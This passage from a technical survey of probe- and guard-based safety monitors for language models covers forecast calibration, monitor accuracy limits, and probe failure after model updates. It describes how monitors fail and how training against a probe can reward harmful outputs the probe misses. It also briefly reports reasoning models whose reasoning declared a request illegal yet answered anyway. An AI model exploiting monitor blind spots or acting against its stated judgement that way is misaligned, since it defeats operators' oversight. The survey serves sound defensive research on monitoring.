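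Another way to remove the delay is to score every likely candidate for the next token before the program draws one, so that the score is ready whichever candidate it draws. Zeng, Shang and colleagues (2024) built an early system of this kind in *Root Defence Strategies*. Their classifier takes a hidden state from the top layer, reduces it to a few numbers and applies a linear formula. To score a candidate, it needs the hidden state that the base model would compute after processing that candidate, and running the full model on each of ten candidates would take ten times as much computation as ordinary generation.

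Zeng and colleagues predict these hidden states instead. A small network $E$, made of one linear layer and one transformer layer, takes the current hidden state $h$ and the vector $e_a$ that represents candidate $a$:

$$\hat h_a=E(h,e_a),\qquad \text{score}_a=w\cdot P(\hat h_a-u)+c.$$

Here $u$ is the average hidden state in the training data, $P$ reduces the difference to its main components, and $w$ and $c$ are trained weights. In a base model with 32 layers, each candidate adds a little under 4% of a full run. The idea for $E$ comes from speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by drafting tokens with a network that needs less computation. The quality of the predicted hidden states limits the quality of the scores.

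Zeng and colleagues trained the classifier on 100 harmful prompts, labelled 1, and 100 harmless ones, then applied it to responses. It couldn't reliably separate harmful from harmless tokens, and when the prompt was harmful, it tended to score refusals higher than harmful answers. The method uses this pattern by choosing the candidate with the highest score, although the paper calls the number a harm score. A classifier can therefore help choose among words even if its output would mislead an operator who displayed it as a measure of risk.

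### The best possible forecast

A module that forecasts the finished response must also account for every token still to be sampled. The ideal forecast after token $t$ is the value of the prefix, $V_t$, which is a martingale: $V_t=\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}\mid\text{prefix}]$. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) compares such a process to a fair game. If the prefix gave any reason to expect the forecast to rise on average, the forecast should already be higher.

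No other forecast based on the prefix has a smaller expected squared error. If the final score $R$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other, the error that remains is its variance,

$$\operatorname{Var}(R\mid\text{prefix})=V_t(1-V_t).$$

The martingale property also shows when this uncertainty disappears. Changes in the value at different tokens are uncorrelated, so if the response ends at token $T$, where $V_T=R$, then

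$$V_t(1-V_t)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{s=t}^{T-1}(V_{s+1}-V_s)^2\;\Big|\;\text{prefix}\Bigr].$$

In the flatmate example, the value was 0.20 after the opening sentence, and the next word was "I" with a probability of 75% or "That" with a probability of 25%:

| The text so far ends with | Value | Least possible squared error |
|---|---|---|
| "is illegal." | 0.20 | 0.160 |
| "I" | 0.04 | 0.038 |
| "That" | 0.68 | 0.218 |

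Seeing the next word reduces the average error to 0.083, which removes 48% of the uncertainty. But if the next word is "That", the outcome becomes harder to predict. The average error of the best possible forecast has to fall as the text grows, but the forecast can become less certain in a particular response.

If one in five responses that begin with a given sentence turn harmful, a module that outputs 0.20 after that sentence is correct. A better module couldn't predict the outcome more reliably at that point. Waiting for more text would help, and so would making the base model's choices less random.

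A text-reading guard has another source of error if its predictions don't account for which continuations the base model tends to write. StreamGuard, from *Predict, Don't React*, learns the average risk over continuations from four other language models. If those models were equally likely to write "I" and "That" here, and the later risks were unchanged, the guard would learn a value of 0.36. Its expected squared error would be $0.160+(0.36-0.20)^2\approx0.186$.

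How random the sampling is depends on how widely the base model spreads its probability across tokens. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) study this randomness, without any supervision score, in *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale*. At each step, they subtract the model's probabilities from a vector with a 1 for the drawn token and a 0 for every other token. They prove that the running sum of these differences is a martingale and that its expected squared length is the expected sum of $1-p(y_t)$, where $p(y_t)$ is the model's probability for the drawn token. Experiments on models with 1 to 72 billion weights agreed closely with the formula.

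Their result also leads to a limit on how uncertain a supervision score can be. If every value lies between 0 and 1, a single draw can add a variance of at most half the expected $1-p(y)$. Adding up the draws gives

$$V_t(1-V_t)\le\frac12\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{s>t}\bigl(1-p(y_s)\bigr)\;\Big|\;\text{prefix}\Bigr].$$

For a 20-token answer in which the drawn tokens have an average probability of 0.99, the right side is 0.1. The value must then be below 0.12 or above 0.88 before the answer begins, so the outcome is nearly settled. For a 300-token response with an average probability of 0.9, the right side is 15, which doesn't constrain the value because $V_t(1-V_t)$ can never exceed 0.25. Many of the uncertain choices in a long response may be between synonyms that don't affect the outcome.

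### How to test a trained module

A builder can test a trained module against these properties by sampling many responses from the base model at its normal temperature and recording the score at every token. The score should not drift on average, over the whole sample or within any group of prefixes the builder can define in advance, such as medical questions, prefixes of 100 tokens or prefixes with a score near 0.3. If scores near 0.3 average 0.35 twenty tokens later, the module should have given those prefixes about 0.35.

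The Doob decomposition splits any sequence of scores into a martingale and a predictable trend, and the trend is zero for the ideal forecast. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) uses a similar check, testing consequences of the martingale property to find out whether language models learn from examples in the prompt as a Bayesian would. In an experiment with normally distributed data, comparing the averages of the values and of their squares was usually enough to reveal violations.

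*Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) develops a more complete test with artificial observations. For a yes-or-no outcome, this amounts to taking the module's *next* score, say 0.27, and tossing a coin that comes up heads 27% of the time. If the scores are a martingale, the current score is a correct forecast for that coin, so among all prefixes with a current score of 0.2, the coins should come up heads 20% of the time. This test doesn't need a judge to rate any response.

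However, a module can pass all these tests and be useless. If it always outputs 0.1, its score never changes and so has no trend. The builder also has to compare the scores with outcomes, but the ordinary squared error mixes the module's mistakes with chance. For a score $\hat s$,

$$\mathbb{E}[(R-\hat s)^2]=\mathbb{E}[V(1-V)]+\mathbb{E}[(V-\hat s)^2].$$

Only the last term comes from the module's error. If the true value is 0.2 and the module outputs 0.3, chance contributes 0.16 and the module's error contributes 0.01.

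Two fresh rollouts from each prefix are enough to separate the terms. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be their final scores. Since the rollouts are independent,

$$\mathbb{E}[(R_1-\hat s)(R_2-\hat s)]=\mathbb{E}[(V-\hat s)^2].$$

With 5,000 prefixes and values around 0.2, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.002, so a typical mistake of 0.1 would be easy to detect. The method doesn't detect the judge's own mistakes, and it is meant for forecasts, not onset scores.

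### What the hidden states retain

The ideal forecast uses the entire prefix, while a linear probe uses a single hidden state. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different texts almost never produce the same last-layer hidden state at the final token, even though several steps inside a transformer can turn different inputs into the same output. A function is injective if it gives different outputs for different inputs.

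The proof treats the distance between the hidden states of two different texts as a function of the model's weights. This function is smooth enough that it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that randomly drawn weights have zero probability of landing in. The proof rules out the first case by constructing weights that give the two texts different hidden states. It then shows that gradient descent doesn't move the weights into the set where the distance is zero. The result assumes randomly drawn starting weights, a finite number of training steps with step sizes below 1, and smooth activation functions of the kind that most language models use.

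Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for exceptions by running 100,000 texts through several language models and comparing about five billion pairs of hidden states. None of the pairs coincided. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, far above their threshold of 0.000001 for counting two states as the same.

The theorem assumes numbers of unlimited precision, so it can't guarantee that every long conversation has its own hidden state when precision is limited. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more possible texts than that once the length passes about 3,900 tokens, so some of them must share a hidden state. Nearly all of these texts are gibberish, though, and the texts people actually write may keep distinct hidden states at much greater lengths.

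For shorter texts, the final hidden state contains enough information in principle for the ideal forecast, but extracting that information is a separate problem. Nikolaou and colleagues give a procedure that recovers a text exactly from the hidden states at every position. It tries possible first tokens until one produces the observed hidden state, keeps that token, and then does the same for each later position. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test texts of 20 tokens each, in 28 seconds on average. Recovering the text from only the final hidden state is also possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

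*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) applies a more practical standard and counts a model as invertible only if someone can actually find the function that recovers the input. That standard suits parallel modules better, because a linear probe computes one weighted sum and can't search through the vocabulary. Even a module that recovered the text would still have to judge it, as a text-reading guard does. Injectivity means that a poor score need not be due to missing information, which fits the earlier finding that a side network did far better than a probe on Mistral-7B.

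### Predicting a response from its beginning

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small networks with one hidden layer to predict features of a response from the base model's hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. These features included the length of the response, the number of steps in a solution, the animal that would appear in a story, and whether the final answer to a multiple-choice question would be correct.

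The networks predicted all of these better than chance on four families of models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Predictions were still better than chance when the test questions came from a different dataset. Within each family, larger models' responses were easier to predict. When asked to estimate the length of their own answers, the models were much less accurate than the networks.

Prediction doesn't require a plan, although Dong and colleagues call this planning. A network that recognises a hard medical question can predict that a wrong answer is more likely. Dong and colleagues compared their classifiers with random guessing, which a classifier that reads the prompt might also beat. The distinction matters little for a supervision score, because an operator can use a correct forecast whatever its cause.

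All the responses came from greedy decoding, so the prompt fully determined each one. Chance therefore can't explain the prediction errors, which must come from the limits of the small networks and their training data. Dong and colleagues leave sampled responses for future work and suggest predicting averages over about ten samples, or whole distributions. With sampling, some of the same targets would be harder for any module to predict.

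Dong and colleagues also applied the trained networks at later points in the response. Accuracy was high at the beginning, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. An ideal forecast can't become less accurate on average as the response grows, because it still has all the earlier information. Dong and colleagues suggest that the model concentrates on local wording in the middle. But they had trained the networks on hidden states from the end of the prompt, and those in the middle of a response may have a different form. Training on prefixes of every length would show which explanation is right. A module with its own attention could also read earlier hidden states, which a probe can't do.

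Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested how well a linear probe on a model's hidden states during reasoning could predict whether its final answer would be safe. They gave harmful prompts to reasoning models whose later fine-tuning had undone some of their safety training. The reasoning text was often misleading. For example, one model wrote that a request was illegal and that it shouldn't answer, then answered anyway.

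They measured F1 with safe answers as the class to find. A system that calls every answer safe already gets a substantial F1, which one can calculate from the share of safe answers and which the table includes for comparison. The prompts came from StrongREJECT, and the models had written up to 500 tokens of reasoning:

| Reasoning model | Every answer called safe | GPT-4.1-nano, reads the reasoning | Harm classifier, reads the reasoning | Linear probe |
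|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 42.5 | 52.1 | 51.8 | 69.1 |
| s1.1-14B | 24.6 | 42.9 | 46.8 | 54.8 |
| s1.1-32B | 61.9 | 51.6 | 66.2 | 75.1 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 37.0 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 56.3 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 41.1 | 37.7 | 52.2 | 58.0 |

The probe was best on every model, though its lead is less certain on R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen-7B. On R1-Llama-8B, a harm classifier that checked the reasoning paragraph by paragraph beat the probe, 61.1 to 54.2, on the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. On R1-Qwen-7B, the two were about equal on that measure.

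Chan and colleagues then gave the probe only the beginning of the reasoning. On the smallest s1.1 model, its F1 rose steadily from about 50 with no reasoning to between 75 and 80 with all of it. They conclude that a monitor needs about half of the reasoning to predict reliably. If the share of safe answers was the same as in the table, an F1 of 50 is only a little better than calling every answer safe, so the probe's predictions from the prompt alone were weak.

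Probes trained on complete reasoning forecast better than probes trained specifically to predict a later outcome. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that the models often settle on a response early and then elaborate on it. If so, the value changes little after that point, so a judgement of the current state also works as a forecast.

The gradual improvement doesn't show how much the probe could have predicted earlier. Some of the uncertainty at the start may have come from chance, which no module can remove, and some from information in the hidden states that a linear formula couldn't extract. Sampling several continuations from each prefix could separate the two. The experiments also cover only harmful prompts and one kind of failure, so they don't show whether a probe could forecast a factual error in an ordinary answer.

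### Limits on computation and labels

Under greedy decoding, the prompt determines the whole response, so the value to be predicted is exactly 0 or 1 before the first token. A small module may still be unable to predict it. The surest way to find the value is to generate the response, which takes 300 runs of the base model for 300 tokens. A side network that adds 1% to one run has one thirty-thousandth of that computation. It can still succeed if the outcome follows a simple pattern, as a refusal often does, but there is much less reason to expect it to predict whether a long calculation will contain an error.

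*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some language models accept harmful prompts that no external filter much faster than the model can tell apart from harmless ones. The theorem covers filters that have no access to the model's weights or hidden states while in use, such as a small guard that reads only text. A parallel module receives the results of the base model's own computation, so the theorem doesn't rule out an accurate one, but it also doesn't show that one exists for every model. The theorem establishes that such language models can exist, but doesn't establish how common they are.

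Ball and colleagues conclude that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgement, but their proof depends on cutting the filter off from the base model's computation. A parallel module has its own weights and output but shares that computation, so their conclusion isn't a direct objection to the Doppelgänger.

Labels can limit a detector's accuracy regardless of how much computation it uses. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, study a detector that must decide whether a language model ever produces a false statement. They represent each possible state of the world by the set of statements that would be true in it. The detector receives true statements one at a time and can ask whether the model would produce any given statement. It succeeds if, after some finite time, its verdict is correct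 and stays correct.

They prove that this is possible only if the detector could also work out from true statements alone which world it is in, which it can't do for most collections of possible worlds. Suppose the language model can produce every statement in a list numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In one world they are all true, and in each of the others only the first $n$ are true, with a different $n$ for each world. After seeing statements 1 to 1,000, the detector can't tell whether statement 1,001 is false or just hasn't come up yet. If it ever concludes that all the statements are true, it may be wrong, because the true ones may stop at the last one it has seen. If it never concludes this, it fails in the world where they are all true.

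The example in Karbasi and colleagues' paper doesn't illustrate the difficulty. It uses worlds in which the true statements are the multiples of some number. A detector can soon identify that number by computing the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has received. The paper mistakenly says that no detector exists for these worlds, but this doesn't affect the theorem.

With labelled false statements, the problem becomes solvable for every countable collection of worlds. The detector checks whether the language model would produce each statement labelled false, and concludes that the model hallucinates as soon as it finds one the model would produce. This method is closer to looking up every answer than to learning what errors look like. It will find a falsehood if the model produces any, because the theorem assumes that every possible statement eventually appears with a correct label.

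Parallel modules meet only some of these assumptions. Builders usually train them on labelled errors, so the impossibility result doesn't apply to them. Even a module trained only on correct text might escape it, because the module can read the language model's hidden states, which may provide further clues about what is true. Karbasi and colleagues' detector observes only which statements the model can produce. The positive result doesn't apply either. A module learns from limited examples, some mislabelled, and must judge a particular response to a particular prompt, whereas the theorem doesn't include prompts and concerns only whether the model ever errs. Labelled errors are still worth collecting, but the theorem doesn't establish how many a module needs or how accurately it will score claims it hasn't seen.

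## What happens to the score when the language model changes

Training fits a parallel module to one version of the base model. Fine-tuning the base model, compressing it or replacing it with a new release can make the module's scores wrong in two ways. The new version may compute different hidden states for the same text, while the module's weights are still fitted to the old ones. It may also continue the same prefix differently, so forecasts learned from the old version can be wrong even for a guard that reads only text.

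### How far the value can move

In the flatmate example, the old base model followed "is illegal." with "I" 75% of the time and "That" 25% of the time, which gave a value of 0.20. If an update swaps these two probabilities and changes nothing else, the value becomes $0.25\times0.04+0.75\times0.68=0.52$. A module that was exactly right before the update now understates the risk by 0.32.

There is a general limit on such shifts. Let $P(y)$ and $Q(y)$ be the probabilities that the old and the new model continue a given prefix with $y$. The total variation distance between them is

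$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_y|P(y)-Q(y)|.$$

It equals the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for any set of continuations. It is 0 if the models behave identically and 1 if they never write the same thing. For a final score $R(y)$ between 0 and 1, the value changes by

$$V_Q-V_P=\sum_y R(y)\bigl(Q(y)-P(y)\bigr)\le\sum_{y:\,Q(y)>P(y)}\bigl(Q(y)-P(y)\bigr)=\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

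The middle step holds because the sum is largest when $R$ is 1 for every continuation that has become more likely and 0 for the rest. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives the same limit on how far the value can fall.

Nobody can add up the differences over all possible continuations, so in practice one uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is easier to estimate from samples:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

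This is the average log-ratio of the old model's probability to the new model's, over text that the old model writes. Its unit is the nat. Pinsker's inequality states that the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so

$$|V_Q-V_P|\le\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}.$$

The divergence for a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences at its tokens, so small differences add up. At 0.001 nats per token, the probabilities of two equally likely words shift only to about 52% and 48%. Over 500 tokens, the total is 0.5 nats, and the value can move by up to $\sqrt{0.5/2}=0.5$. To guarantee a shift of at most 0.05 over the same length, the two versions would have to differ by no more than 0.00001 nats per token.

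The swap in the flatmate example shows that the value can move by close to the worst-case amount. The two versions differ at one word, with a divergence of 0.55 nats, which averages 0.0011 nats per token over a 500-token response. If "I" always led to a refusal and "That" always led to harm, the value would move by 0.5, just under the limit of 0.52.

Real updates usually differ by far more than this. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) fine-tuned the same model on the same data with different random seeds. The resulting models differed by 0.086 nats per token on harmless prompts. At that rate, the limit passes 1 after 24 tokens and no longer rules anything out, although many of the differences may be between synonyms. An operator therefore has to measure the shift, for example by having both versions continue the same 1,000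 prefixes and comparing the shares of harmful responses. For shares around 0.2, the standard error of the difference is about 0.02.

### When the hidden states move

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B and applied them unchanged to updated versions of the two models. After quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, the probes' AUC fell by 0.05 or more in only 0.8% to 3.3% of the tests, depending on the method. It fell that far in 43% of the tests after fine-tuning with LoRA and in 54% after fine-tuning with QLoRA.

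Probes for personal data had such a drop in 57% of tests, compared with only 8% for probes that detect requests a model should refuse. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal data, which may explain part of the difference. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so fine-tuning had mostly moved the information rather than erased it. Nearly all of these tests used prompts. In a small comparison, probes on responses lost 0.082 AUC and probes on prompts lost 0.030, which suggests that modules that score responses may lose more accuracy than the prompt tests indicate.

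Other probes have kept working after much larger changes to the language model. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect unsafe prompts on four models that had only been pre-trained. He then applied them to two successors of each model, a chat model and one trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. On XSTest, the AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. A linear probe's score changes only when activations move along its weight vector, and part of the rotation was apparently in other directions.

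The two studies may disagree because they took hidden states from different positions. Duan used the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to start its response, while Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that probes for a text's authorship worked almost as well when moved between pre-trained and post-trained models, provided they read positions within the text. At the last position, authorship became harder to decode after post-training in four of six model families. A module that scores each new token has to use the latest hidden state, so its setup may be closer to Duan's.

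A module may need a new threshold even if it still ranks texts correctly. If an update to the language model raises every score by the same amount, the AUC stays the same but more harmless texts cross the old threshold. For example, if the scores of harmless texts follow a normal distribution and the threshold allows 1% false alarms, a rise of one standard deviation increases the false alarm rate to 9%.

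Shire and Kim set the thresholds of linear probes to give a 1% false-alarm rate on prompts and ran 18 tests on public model updates. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one, but the AUC never changed by more than 0.006. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.0% to 15.1% between the pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of the instruction-tuned model, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%.

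The error in the false-alarm rate also depends on the content of the fine-tuning data. After 100 training steps on general instructions, the rate was typically off its target by a factor of 1.4, compared with 4.6 after 100 steps on safety data. An operator who combines safety training with a module should expect to reset the threshold often.

The threshold is easy to reset when the language model changes. Shire and Kim scored stored harmless prompts with the new model and chose a new threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, without any new labels. In nine tests, this brought the average false-alarm rate to within 2% of its target. Resetting the threshold can't restore lost accuracy, though. For the pre-trained Mistral-7B, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% afterwards with the new threshold.

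Duan repairs a module by changing its input. The method runs unlabelled text through both versions of the base model, fits a linear map $A$ from the new hidden states to the old ones, and computes the score from $Ah$, where $h$ is the new hidden state. This repaired all 111 failed probes in Duan's test, where success meant recovering half of the lost AUC or getting back above 0.70. A module repaired this way also needs a new threshold, because its false-alarm rate can stay off target. When Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map in 27 settings each, the rate was still off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 settings with one kind and in 13 with the other.

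A builder can also give the probe an input that changes less between models. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, replace the hidden states with their angles to the hidden states of a few hundred fixed example texts. These angles stay the same if an update rotates all hidden states together. Moving the probe to another model requires running that model once over the example texts, but no labels. In one test, probes had to tell safe from unsafe responses that several models gave to BeaverTails prompts. For each model, the researchers took the probe that had transferred best among the other models. These probes averaged an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.95 for probes of the same kind trained on the model itself. Bakker and Louizos also report that probes using these angles lose less performance than ordinary ones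 after model updates.

### Longer and unfamiliar inputs

Scores can also fail while the base model stays the same, because users may start sending different text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied this at Google DeepMind with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on harmful requests placed among entire code repositories:

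| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted average, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

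Averaging the scores across a long prompt dilutes the signal from a short harmful request. The long harmless prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens, and a harmful request of 500 tokens would make up less than 0.1% of the tokens in a prompt that long. Taking the highest score avoids dilution, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. Taking the highest average over ten neighbouring tokens was a good compromise. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

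This work informed the probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini, but it covers only what users send, not what the model writes. A module that scores the latest token doesn't average over the whole text, so dilution should affect it less. Changes in content can do as much damage as changes in length. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but the same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench, another test set.

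### Guards that read only text

A guard that reads text can stay in place when the operator changes the base model, and its training targets can be reused to train other guards. *Predict, Don't React* reports that StreamGuard's targets were attached to stretches of text rather than to positions in one model's tokens, so the same targets could train guards built on Gemma 3 and Qwen3, which divide text into different tokens. The Gemma guard with 1 billion weights had an average F1 of 81.3 on responses, compared with 80.2 for the Llama guard of the same size. It also missed fewer unsafe responses in the timing test, 3.5% compared with 5.5%. A Gemma guard with 0.3 billion weights had an average F1 of only 75.3.

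The developers reused the labels but not the trained weights, so each new guard needed its own training. The experiment does not show that a forecast stays correct when a different model writes the text. StreamGuard learned how four models tend to continue a prefix, and a new base model may continue it differently from all of them.

### What to retrain and recheck

Updating the language model can make a forecast label wrong even if the text hasn't changed, because the label describes the old model's continuations. An onset label stays correct because it depends only on the text.

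| Module | Old weights after an update | Old labels after an update |
|---|---|---|
| Onset score from hidden states | may fail | still correct |
| Forecast from hidden states | may fail | may be wrong |
| Onset score from text | still usable | still correct |
| Forecast from text | biased if continuations change | may be wrong |

The builder can retrain an onset module by running the new base model over the stored responses and pairing the new hidden states with the old labels. Adding some responses from the new model is advisable, since it may write in a style that the stored responses don't cover. A forecasting module needs new rollouts or newly judged responses from the new model.

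Before retraining anything, the operator should have the new model answer a stored set of harmless prompts and count the false alarms. With 1,000 responses and a target rate of 1%, the expected count is ten, with a standard deviation of about three, so a doubling of the rate would be noticeable but a rise to 1.3% would not. The operator should also test the module on labelled harmful responses, because a module that has stopped detecting anything also raises few false alarms. If the module still ranks responses well, a new threshold is enough. If it doesn't, the builder can try realignment, then retrain if that fails. After quantization, the same two checks on a smaller sample are usually enough.

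### The score as a training reward

An operator might also train the base model to get better scores from the module. The base model's weights would then no longer be frozen, so it could become less helpful. Its hidden states and continuations would also move away from those the module was trained on.

This training also differs from an ordinary update because it rewards responses that the module wrongly scores well. Suppose 10% of a model's responses to risky prompts are harmful and the module misses a tenth of those. Then 1% of the responses to these prompts are harmful but score well. If the reward also includes helpfulness, these responses can get a higher reward than a refusal because they do what the user asked. Training makes them more common, so the average reward can keep rising while the responses become less safe. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It happened in Bai and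 colleagues' early models, which recommended therapy to mildly unhappy users.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests the use of probe scores to train a language model. The gradient passes through the probe into the language model, and a KL penalty keeps the model's output close to the original's. According to the paper, a frozen probe's score for an unwanted behaviour can fall while the behaviour persists, so one version of the method continues training the probe on the model's new hidden states after each update. The paper reports a better balance between safety and usefulness than direct preference optimisation or steering, with fewer training examples.

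Training against a probe can therefore be useful, but updating the probe corrects only for changes in the model's hidden states. If the labels wrongly treat a kind of harmful response as safe, every new version of the probe will learn the same error, and training will continue to reward those responses. An operator who trains this way still needs a separate module for supervision, one whose score never enters the reward and whose labels come from a different source. The builder has to fit that module to the finished model.
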